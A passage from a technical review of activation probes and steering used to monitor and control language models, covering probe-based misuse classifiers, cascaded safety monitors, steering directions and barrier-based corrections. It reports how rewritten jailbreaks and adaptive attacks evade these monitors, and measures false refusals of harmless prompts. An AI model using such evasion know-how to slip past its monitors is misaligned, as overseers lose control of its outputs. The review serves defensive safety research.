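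Adversarial prompts remained a problem. The selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), but 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to be harder to detect. Flash missed 21% of the rewritten attacks. The linear probe with a moving average missed 14% of them, but it also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the defence.

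### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were separate models that checked prompts and replies, trained on data generated from written rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that protects against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It monitors the reply as the model writes it, so it must make a decision at every token.

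That creates a difficulty in training, since each label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless words, after which only one becomes harmful. An ordinary loss pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared opening. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first average the readings over a sliding window of 16 tokens, giving smoothed readings z(t). They then weight the loss at each token by

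w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σₖ exp(z(k)/τ)

where τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the highest readings dominate.

Suppose the smoothed readings at three tokens are −3, −3 and 3, and the last token has 99.5% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.06, compared with 2.05 under equal weighting, so the probe is barely penalized for its low readings at the start. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 3.03, compared with 1.05 under equal weighting. This heavier penalty suits a monitor that stops the reply at the first alarm, because one high reading is enough to cut off a harmless exchange.

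The test set was about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to extract harmful information. Each classifier's threshold was set so that it refused 0.1% of the chats in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The smoothing and the weighted loss each improved the probe, and using both worked best. A probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. This is direct evidence that reading several layers can work better than reading one, at least with a large training set. The all-layer probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, but flagged more harmless science questions.

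Reading all the layers still takes very little compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token on a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. The team chose the mixing weight on the test data, which slightly overstates the combination's performance, but an equal mix was nearly as good.

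In the final system, the probe reads all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to the Haiku classifier. The decision then depends on both scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Keeping the probe's score lets the second stage use the first stage's result. Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which the monitor scores real exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, a million exchanges would lead to about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals if the system acted on its flags.

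| System | Computation (first generation = 100) | Serious failures found by attackers | Share of traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees both sides | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

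The much-quoted 40-fold reduction in computation compares the last system with the second, which uses the most computation of the four. Compared with the earlier cascade, the reduction is eightfold. A newer and better optimised second-stage model accounted for a factor of three in the earlier reduction, so cascading was only partly responsible for it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computation on traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers.

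The same post reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, measured from the 0.38% that Anthropic published for the original classifiers. The rebuilt version in the table refused only 0.073%, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. The 0.05% also covers all flagged queries, including harmful ones. With 100 harmful exchanges per million, up to a fifth of the flags could be correct.

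An attack counts as a serious failure if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The final system has the lowest failure rate, but one failure is too few to show that it is more robust than the earlier cascade. At the earlier cascade's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one failure about 48% of the time. The evidence that the probe saves computation is much stronger than the evidence that it stops more attacks.

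### Probes in deployed models

Google and Anthropic both use probes on their own models. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect misuse for cyberattacks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model so capable at cybersecurity that the company gave access only to selected partners, for defensive work. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cybersecurity chapter, probes monitored three categories of use: prohibited activities such as developing computer worms, high-risk work such as writing exploits, and common dual-use work such as finding vulnerabilities. An alarm did not block the exchange. Legitimate security work would trigger many alarms, so blocking would have obstructed the defenders the release was meant to help.

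Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5 does block some requests. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, describes the model's safeguards as a probe that checks all traffic and escalates flagged conversations to a language-model classifier. Users can look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, and vetted security professionals can have some blocks lifted. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the default cyber safeguards resemble those of Fable 5. This suggests that Fable 5 uses a similar cascade, although Anthropic does not specify how the classifiers work in its post on that model.

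OpenAI has also used cascades, but with a first stage that filters by topic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cite its 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, where a fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about a topic such as biology, and a second classifier that needs more compute examines the conversations the first one selects. A topic filter sends many harmless biology questions to the second stage, but an attacker has to disguise the subject of the conversation as well as its intent to avoid the stronger classifier.

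## Choosing the direction in which to push

When a monitor detects a problem, the operator can respond by steering the model, which requires a direction in activation space. The probe's weights are an obvious candidate. Moving the activations along them raises the probe's reading but may do little to change the property itself, even if the probe detects that property well.

### Adding a vector and removing a component

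The simplest intervention adds a vector to the activation:

h ← h + αv

Subramani (2026) recounts in *Harnessing the Latent Space* that the term "steering vector" first meant a vector that makes an unmodified model produce one exact sentence. Subramani and colleagues found such vectors by gradient descent. They then subtracted the average vector for negative restaurant reviews from the average for positive ones, and could use the difference to change a sentence's sentiment. A weak push toward negative sentiment left "the taste is excellent!" unchanged, while stronger pushes produced garbled text about a bitter taste.

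The other basic intervention, called ablation or projection, removes whatever the activation contains along a direction:

h ← h − (v̂ · h) v̂

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. Suppose v̂ = (1, 0). Ablation turns both (3, 4) and (5, 4) into (0, 4), whereas adding −3v̂ turns them into (0, 4) and (2, 4). A probe along v̂ reads zero after ablation, but zero is not always neutral. If readings on ordinary text average 10, ablation is itself a large push.

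Ablating one direction can also leave others that have the same effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies when a model detects that experimenters have added a concept vector to its activations. The experimenters projected the mean-difference direction out of the vectors the model had detected, and extracted three perpendicular directions from what remained. Steering along any one of the three still triggered detection.

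### Why a good probe can be a poor push

In the earlier two-feature example, the best linear detector was (1, −0.8). Pushing along it would also lower the second feature, which is unrelated to the property. The difference in means, (1, 0), avoids this, but it too may be a direction that later layers do not use.

Sometimes the same direction can be used both to detect a property and to steer the model. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts separates the two, and ablating it stops a model from refusing harmful requests. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, tested how far this generalises, mainly on Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model with 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 values.

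### Code fences

When Galeone and colleagues asked for JSON, a format for structured data, the model always wrapped its answer in a markdown code fence. They built a direction from the unembedding matrix, which has a row for each token and converts the final activation into token scores. Adding a token's row to the activation raises that token's score. They took the row for an opening brace, subtracted the row for the fence marker and scaled the result to length 1.

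Projecting the last token's activation onto this direction separated fenced from clean output. Adding the direction at layers 20 to 25 with α = 3.5 removed the fence on every arithmetic query tested, and the answers were still correct. None of 100 random directions of the same length removed it, nor did any of 10 directions built from irrelevant token pairs.

This agreement is partly built in, because the direction measures roughly the same difference in scores that the output layer uses to choose between the two tokens, and a push along it changes that difference directly. A direction computed instead from the activations for fenced and clean output was nearly perpendicular to this one.

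### Invented entities

The second behaviour was making up answers about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. Galeone and colleagues wrote 50 such questions and 50 matched questions about real entities. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two sets perfectly (AUC 1.000). The names sound invented, so the probe may have relied partly on their spelling. The length of the name's input embedding, which exists before any layer runs, gave 83% accuracy. However, one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUC of 0.993.

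The hand-picked detector and the refusal direction are both differences between average rows of the unembedding matrix. The detector is the average row for cautious opening words ("I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This") minus the average for confident ones ("The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1"). The refusal direction is the average for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" minus the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". The cosine between them was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees (a cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). A second detector, the difference in mean activation between invented and real entities, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction. Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.02.

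| Intervention | Effect on questions about invented entities |
| --- | --- |
| Adding the hand-picked detector, α = 15 | Fabrication fell from about 70% to about 40% |
| Adding the difference in means | Fabrication increased |
| Amplifying a sparse-autoencoder feature up to 50 times | No change in refusals |
| Ablating the 500 most discriminating neurons in layer 15 | No change |

The hand-picked detector caused no false refusals on the 50 real questions. Its partial success is unsurprising, since adding it raises the scores of words like "Unfortunately" whether or not the model has detected anything. The difference in means may have failed because it contrasts two kinds of question rather than two kinds of answer. At the last layer, the model gave about 99% probability to "Nor", the start of the invented name, and removing the detecting component barely changed this.

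Galeone and colleagues then rotated the detector toward the refusal direction:

d(θ) = cos θ · d(detector) + sin θ · d(refusal⊥)

where refusal⊥ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detector, scaled to length 1. On 20 invented entities, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave between 80% and 90% refusals at α = 15, so the choice of 15 degrees rests on a difference of one question from the unrotated detector. They then tested that angle on new questions:

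| Questions | Refused without a push | Refused with the 15-degree direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 with obviously invented names | 40% | 73% |
| 30 with plausible invented facts | 13% | 60% |

The push caused one false refusal among 55 questions about real entities. This test did not include the unrotated detector or random directions. The push as a whole clearly increased refusals, but there is no evidence that the rotation contributed.

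### What the cosine measures

Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detector and a control direction does not predict whether steering will work. The cosine between a detector built from activations and the control direction was near chance even for code fences, which were easy to steer. Detectors for the same thing can also differ widely in direction. The study's two detectors for invented entities both separated the classes almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11.

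A comparison of behaviour distinguished the two cases. The direction that controlled fencing also detected it almost perfectly, while the refusal direction detected invented entities with an AUC of only about 0.7. This comparison covers just two behaviours, so it only suggests what to test next.

They regard the cosine as a stable signature of the gap because it lies between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and barely changes with instruction tuning (0.1197 before and 0.1200 after). However, most of the 0.12 could come from overlap between the word lists. "I" is on the positive side of both directions and "The" is on the negative side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If the rows for different words were unrelated and equally long, these three words alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The lists were the same for every model, so the overlap could also help explain why the cosine is stable.

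The models had 1 to 9 billion parameters, and most conditions used 20 to 55 questions. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma had almost the same cosine as the small Gemma but was hard to steer.

### A test along a whole family of directions

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran a better-controlled comparison on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They varied the direction continuously:

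w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

A small λ gives a direction that corrects strongly for Σ, the covariance within each class, and a very large λ gives the plain difference in means. At each of 14 points they measured how well the direction detected a concept and how far a push along it changed behaviour. A stronger push changes more of everything, so they compared directions at the same side effect, which they defined as

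K = average over neutral sentences of Σ p₀ log(p₀ / p)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p₀ and p are their probabilities without and with the push. K is zero if the push leaves the predictions unchanged.

In every combination of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was. This pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's preference between true and false answers 21–64% as far as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and an intermediate direction steered 27–56% better. The intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when the probe and the push used matching texts.

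Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models toward "I don't know" on factual questions. They counted a wrong answer as uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further samples, and as confident if it did so in at least four. The table gives the rise in abstentions, in percentage points:

| Model | Uncertain errors, difference in means | Uncertain errors, random direction | Confident errors, difference in means |
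| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 1 | 2 |

The difference in means worked here, although it had backfired for Galeone and colleagues. This is likely because Sadeghi and Becker labelled each question by the model's own answers. Most of the positive examples were abstentions, so the vector pointed from answering toward abstaining.

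The push rarely corrected a wrong answer, and a push in a random direction did so about as often. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along probe directions for hallucination corrected 0% of cases across several model architectures and sizes. An operator can therefore use such a probe to trigger an abstention or a document search, but should not expect pushing along its direction to supply the missing fact.

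### What predicts success

Properties of the training examples are a better guide to how well a steering vector will work than its angle to a detector. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but they often pushed individual cases the wrong way. Steering worked better when the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes were well separated. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also finds that separation correlates with steerability across model families, after controlling for major confounders.

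Pushing along a direction that separates two groups of activations can still have the wrong effect. The activations for invented and real entities were perfectly separable, but pushing along the difference between their means increased fabrication.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a successful push does not identify a unique direction, according to Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Their argument starts from the first-order effect of a push on the token scores o:

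o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Here J is the Jacobian of the scores with respect to the activation. If some non-zero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, it lies in the null space of J, and

J(v + v₀) = Jv

Then v plus any multiple of v₀ has the same first-order effect as v, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to first order.

The algebra is correct, but such a v₀ may not exist. J has one row per token in the vocabulary and one column per activation value. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns. A matrix of that shape can have rank 4,096, in which case only the zero vector satisfies the condition. J also changes with the prompt, so v₀ would have to lie in J's null space for every prompt.

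Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that the rank could be this high and rely on an "effective rank", which ignores singular values below a small fraction of the largest. This gives only approximate equivalence. For example, take two activation values and three tokens:

```
J = [ 1   0    ]      v  = (1, 0)    Jv         = (1, 0,    1)
    [ 0   0.01 ]      v₀ = (0, 1)    J(v + v₀)  = (1, 0.01, 1.01)
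    [ 1   0.01 ]
```

Adding v₀ makes almost no difference, but adding 100v₀ changes the scores as much as v does.

They recorded activations for 200 prompts and counted the directions in which the activations varied appreciably, rather than measuring the rank of J. The count was 57–63 out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and 116–139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5 3B. With 200 prompts, it cannot exceed 199 for any model. It also describes where the activations vary, but not which changes affect the output. They list the missing link between the two among their limitations.

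Their behavioural test added a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector and scored the resulting text for five traits, such as formality and politeness. On average, the scores differed by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. In a later test with several sets of prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute the larger difference to higher variance in the classifier's scores, but higher variance makes a difference measured in standard deviations smaller for a given gap in means.

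The token scores are hard to reconcile with a null space. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as v moved the scores 54–105% as far as v had, while a vector in the null space would barely move them. Replacing v with a random vector moved the scores even further, as Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise, but replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length is a change √2 times as long as adding one. Even if all directions affected the output equally, adding would therefore move the scores only about 0.71 times as far as replacing. The measured ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73 for all five traits in Qwen, and lower in Llama, at 0.47 to 0.68.

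Different vectors can produce the same score on a trait, so successful steering does not prove that a vector represents the trait. Braun and colleagues made vectors using seven prompt types. The vectors often pointed in different directions, and no prompt type clearly worked best. Vectors that score the same on one trait can still affect the rest of the output differently, so the operator has reason to choose between them by their side effects.

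### When steerability appears in training

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in steering saved checkpoints of CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model, toward six emotions. Pushing toward anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, after which the effect rose sharply. The model could write angry text on request well before that. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust came later and gave inconclusive results even at the end. Steerability appeared around the time the activations for each emotion became easier to separate linearly.

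The 68% figure depends on the method. She and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogue before testing it, used ChatGPT to judge the emotion, and applied a push of the same strength at every checkpoint. The typical length of activations can change a lot during training, so the same push may be too weak at one checkpoint and too strong at another.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) scaled the push to the average activation length at each checkpoint and found that steering began to work much earlier. In OLMo 3 7B, vectors for some character traits worked after 0.22% of pretraining. The timing again varied by trait. "Evil" reached its full effect early, while humour was still barely steerable at the end of pretraining. The two studies used different models, traits and ways of extracting vectors, so it is unclear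 how much of the difference in timing is due to scaling.

Vectors from early checkpoints had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final vectors, but they still steered the finished chat model. An operator can therefore try an old vector after a model update, though its strength needs checking again. In OLMo, the "evil" and "sycophantic" vectors had less effect after direct preference optimization, a later training stage that teaches the model to favour some replies over others.

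### Testing a candidate direction

The evidence favours starting with the difference in means between replies that show the behaviour and replies that do not. The operator can also try a few directions from Sadeghi and Becker's family and, if the behaviour depends on a few opening words, a difference of unembedding rows. Each candidate needs testing at several layers. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), probes at two layers of a Qwen model both had an AUC of 1.0, but steering succeeded 75% of the time at one layer and 58.3% at the other.

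A test of steering has to measure behaviour with something other than the probe. Adding αw to the activation, where w is the probe's weights and α is positive, raises the probe's reading by α(w · w), whatever text the model then generates. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports near-perfect control, but it measures how often the probe's own probability reached an extreme target, which does not show that the text changed.

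The operator should compare each candidate with random vectors of the same length, added at the same layers and tokens. A candidate no better than a random vector would beat all of 99 others only 1% of the time. A difference in means computed after shuffling the labels is a useful additional control because, unlike a random vector, it lies where activations normally vary. If the operator has modified a vector, for instance by rotating it, the test should also include the original. If the loop will need to push in both directions, the operator should test both. In the empathy study, a model called Dolphin became more empathetic in 94.4% of cases, but its output broke down when pushed the other way.

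Last, the operator measures side effects, using K on neutral text and error counts on harmless requests close to the target behaviour. K alone is not enough, since two pushes with equal K can disrupt the task itself by different amounts. The operator should set the strengths so that the candidates have equal K before comparing their benefits. The error counts need more cases than most of these studies used, because one false refusal in 55 questions, as in the rotation test, is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

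## Intervening only when a limit is crossed

A steering vector that is always on changes every reply, including harmless ones. A controller that holds a reading at a target value (a setpoint) also intervenes almost constantly, because the reading is rarely exactly on target. For many properties, the operator only needs the reading to stay within a limit, such as a maximum toxicity. The controller can then leave the activations alone while the reading is within that limit.

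### A probe as a switch

The simplest design keeps the fixed steering vector and uses a probe to turn it on. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) uses one vector v to push toward refusal and a second vector c to detect harmful prompts. The score is the cosine similarity between the activation h and its projection onto c. If the score falls on the harmful side of a threshold, the method adds αv. A search over the training examples picks the layer, the threshold and which side counts as harmful. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, the method added αv when the score at layer 7 fell below 0.048.

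Once on, the push stays on for every later forward pass, so one false trigger affects the rest of the reply. These are the refusal rates for three of the models, in percent:

| Model | Harmful prompts, no push | Harmful prompts, conditional push | Harmless prompts, no push | Harmless prompts, conditional push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
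| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

The conditional version is clearly better than keeping the same push always on, which raised refusals on harmless prompts as well. But in the earlier example of a million requests, 100 of them harmful, the Hermes figures would mean that the model refuses 64 more harmful requests and about 14,000 more harmless ones. The harmless test prompts also came from the same collection of everyday instructions as the harmless training prompts. False triggers are probably more common on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

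*ALTSTEER* (2026) lists several successors. AdaSteer varies the strength of the push with the input, and AlphaSteer learns a push designed to leave harmless inputs unaffected. *ALTSTEER* adds a second push toward a constructive alternative, so the user gets more than a refusal.

### The smallest correction for a linear limit

A switch applies the same push whether the reading is slightly or far over the limit. With a linear probe, the controller can calculate how much is needed. Suppose the limit is w · h + b ≤ t, and the present reading exceeds it by

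e = w · h + b − t

A correction δ has to satisfy w · δ ≤ −e. The dot product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths, so δ must be at least e/|w| long. It can be that short only if it points directly opposite to w. The smallest correction is therefore

h ← h − (w · h + b − t) w / |w|²

when e is positive, and no change otherwise. For example:

```
w = (3, 4)   h = (1, 1)   b = 0   t = 2

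reading      3 + 4 = 7
excess       7 − 2 = 5
correction   subtract 5 × (3, 4) / 25 = (0.6, 0.8)
new h        (0.4, 0.2)
new reading  1.2 + 0.8 = 2
```

If the controller always subtracted (0.6, 0.8), it would lower every reading by 5. A harmless reading of 1.4 would drop to −3.6 unnecessarily, and a reading of 22 would fall only to 17.

This correction is the smallest in length, but length is a weak guide to its effect on the text. It also follows the probe's weights w, which are often a poor direction for steering. An operator can keep the limit on the probe but push along another vector v by subtracting e v / (w · v), which also brings the reading exactly to the limit. However, if the cosine between w and v is only 0.12, as it was for one of Galeone and colleagues' pairs, this push is more than eight times as long as the smallest correction.

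### LiSeCo

*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) applies the smallest correction at many layers in turn. Each layer has its own logistic probe, and the operator sets an allowed range for the probe's probability. An upper limit of p corresponds to t = ln(p/(1 − p)), so a limit of 0.5% means keeping the weighted sum below −5.29. Although each correction is the smallest for its own layer, the total over all layers may not be the smallest possible, because finding the best combination would require working backwards through the network for every token.

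The method was tested on three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, with limits on toxicity, negative sentiment and English, the last to make the model write Spanish. The corrections started after layer 8. Afterwards the probe scores lay in the chosen range in every setting, as the formula ensures, but the text followed the limits less closely. A lower limit reliably produced fewer toxic or negative continuations, but even the most extreme limits did not eliminate them. Only the choice of language could be controlled over its full range.

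The language experiment also shows that a reading can satisfy the limit while the text is in the wrong language. On English text like that used in training, Gemma 2 2B switched to Spanish with an average probability of 0.91, according to a separate language classifier. That probability fell to 0.61 on parliamentary proceedings and 0.29 on computer code, and Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese instead. The probes had learned only to distinguish English from Spanish, so French text probably also produced readings within the limit. For Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the probability of Spanish barely fell on the proceedings and was still 0.89 and 0.93 on code.

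Cheng and Amo Alonso also found that the method worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted property. For example, some models took several tokens to switch out of English. They therefore recommend using the method to prevent a problem rather than to recover from one.

### Control barrier functions

A linear limit divides the activation space with a flat boundary. Control engineers have a more general tool, the control barrier function, which can describe a curved boundary and also restricts how quickly the system may approach it. It is a smooth function g(h) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. In discrete steps, the rule is

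g(next) ≥ (1 − α) g(now)

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, a system at g = 10 may fall to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29, and never reaches the boundary. If the system starts outside at g = −10, the same rule forces it back to at least −9, then −8.1. The controller picks the action closest to what the system would have done anyway, among those that obey the rule. (The standard version is in continuous time and requires the rate of change of g to be at least −αg.)

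In robotics, the engineer usually knows the safe set, such as all positions at least a certain distance from a wall. Nobody can write down the set of activations that lead to acceptable text, so for a language model the function has to be learned from labelled examples.

### BarrierSteer

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) learn such functions for four open models and call the method BarrierSteer. They collected replies to known attacks and used a classifier to label each reply safe or unsafe. They gave every token its reply's label, which produced about 2.75 million labelled activations per model, all from layer 20. As a result, the harmless opening words of a harmful reply are labelled unsafe, the problem that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues addressed with a weighted loss.

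By default, four small neural networks each learn one barrier. The training loss penalises a safe activation for every barrier that is negative, and an unsafe activation if no barrier is clearly negative. To enforce several limits at once, BarrierSteer merges them into a smooth version of the minimum:

G = −(1/κ) ln Σₖ exp(−κ gₖ)

With barrier values of 0.5 and 2, G is 0.50 when κ = 10 and 0.30 when κ = 1. G never exceeds the smallest barrier value, so keeping G positive keeps every barrier value positive.

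The correction changes the move from one token's activation to the next, and only if some barrier is negative at the new activation. Take the earlier limit as a barrier, g(h) = 2 − (3, 4) · h. Suppose the previous token's activation was (0.2, 0.2), where g = 0.6, and the network now computes (1, 1), where g = −5. With α = 0.1, the corrected move has to raise g from 0.6 by at least 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The move closest to the original that does so ends at about (0.27, 0.02), where g = 1.1.

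Unlike the smallest correction, this one can leave an activation outside the safe set. If the previous activation had been outside at g = −4, the corrected one would be at −3.5, still outside. Tran and colleagues prove that a safe activation stays safe and that a violation shrinks exponentially, provided that the barrier is close to linear over the length of one move. Successive tokens can have very different activations, so that assumption may often fail.

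The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on harmful requests that were not in the training data, and the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused. SaP is an earlier method with linear limits. The adaptive attack optimises its prompts against the defended model.

| Model | Nine known attacks: no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: no defence | BarrierSteer | Harmless prompts refused: no defence | BarrierSteer |
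| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70 | 53 | 28 | 32 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74 | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72 | 2 | 42 | 43 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62 | 25 | 28 | 29 |

These gains against the known attacks are large and require little extra time. Generating a set of replies with Qwen took 39 seconds, compared with 35 without a defence and 102 with SaP.

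Several details weaken the results. The classifier that labelled the training data also graded the replies, so the barriers may have learned some of its mistakes. The main test used the same nine kinds of attack as the training data. The adaptive attack was not in the training data, and it still succeeded about half the time on Gemma, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs. The paper gives the strength as α = 0.01, but its table of strengths shows that the reported figures for every model except Qwen come from α = 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 61% of the time on Ministral and 73% on Gemma. But doubling Ministral's α to 0.2 raised refusals of harmless prompts to 68% and cut its score on school mathematics problems from 63% to 10%.

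In a second experiment, Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm and merged them. A single barrier reduced Qwen's share of harmful replies from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%. But the 0.9% result used κ = 0.01. At that setting, G is about −ln(14)/0.01 = −264 when all 14 barriers are near zero, so any correction aims far beyond the actual limits. With κ between 5 and 50, where G is close to the true minimum, between 7.6% and 9.0% of replies were harmful. They report only the harmful rate for this experiment, so the effect of such a strong push on harmless requests is unknown.

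### What the guarantees cover

LiSeCo's guarantee is exact but covers only a probe's score at the layer being corrected. BarrierSteer's guarantee is approximate and covers a learned score at layer 20. In both cases, the text is acceptable only if the score is accurate for that activation and later layers do not undo the correction.

Cheng and Amo Alonso state that controlling the activations would also control the text if the probe gave every possible activation the same score that the finished text will get once the remaining layers have processed that activation. They acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice. It is hard to see how it could hold exactly, because later layers also use the activations of earlier tokens, and because the model samples its words at random, so the same activation can lead to different texts.

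The correction can make the score less accurate. A probe learns from activations the network produced without steering, and the controller moves new activations to places where the probe may have had no training examples. This is why Cheng and Amo Alonso's condition covers every point in the space. An operator can test for this by labelling text generated under steering and measuring the probe's accuracy on it separately.

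### Side effects compared with always-on steering

Tran and colleagues also used their learned barrier as a plain switch for two fixed pushes, which allows a partial comparison on Gemma 2 9B (all figures in percent):

| Method | Known attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Mathematics problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 19.5 | 28.0 | 74.2 |
| Adding a vector, always | 19.0 | 31.2 | 73.7 |
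| Adding it when the barrier triggers | 18.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Ablating a direction, always | 13.6 | 43.2 | 49.5 |
| Ablating it when the barrier triggers | 12.5 | not reported | not reported |
| BarrierSteer | 0.0 | 32.0 | 73.7 |

Switching the two fixed pushes on only when needed did not weaken them, but neither became an effective defence. Most of BarrierSteer's advantage on this model therefore comes from how it pushes rather than when. The missing figures would show how much harm to ordinary use the switch avoids.

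With BarrierSteer, Qwen's mathematics score fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Always adding a vector, always ablating a direction, and SaP gave similar scores, between 12.4% and 13.1%. Four such different interventions are unlikely to lower the score by nearly the same amount, so the test set-up may have caused the drop.

LiSeCo's text quality stayed close to the unsteered model's in all three tasks. Cheng and Amo Alonso measured quality by how predictable the text was to another language model. In reducing negative sentiment, LiSeCo matched the best always-on method and beat the others.

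If the controller makes no correction during a reply, the reply is exactly what the unsteered model would have written with the same random choices. The controller can therefore have damaged at most the share of harmless replies in which it made at least one correction. That share can be high. LiSeCo on Llama 3 8B checks 24 layers at each of up to 100 tokens, or up to 2,400 checks per reply. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false trigger, 91% of full-length harmless replies would contain at least one correction. Real errors are correlated, so the true share would be lower, and the operator has to measure it on whole replies.

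## Correcting over successive tokens and actions

LiSeCo and BarrierSteer choose each correction from the current activation and at most the one before it, so neither keeps track of whether earlier corrections worked. A loop that runs across tokens or actions can track this, because each output becomes part of the next input and later readings show the effects of earlier corrections.

However, a push affects the probe's readings only after a delay. Suppose the probe and the push are both at layer 20. A push at one token alters layers 21 and above. The next token's activation at layer 20 depends only on the text and on lower layers, which the push didn't alter. So the push can change the next reading only by changing which token the model writes, and a single push often won't do that.

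Once steering has changed the output, the effect can persist after the steering stops. Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, gave a music generator low-pitched openings, steered it toward higher notes for 160 steps and then stopped. Over the last part of the piece, the average pitch was still 11 semitones above that of unsteered music. When they steered back down instead of stopping, the pitch ended up 7.5 semitones too low.

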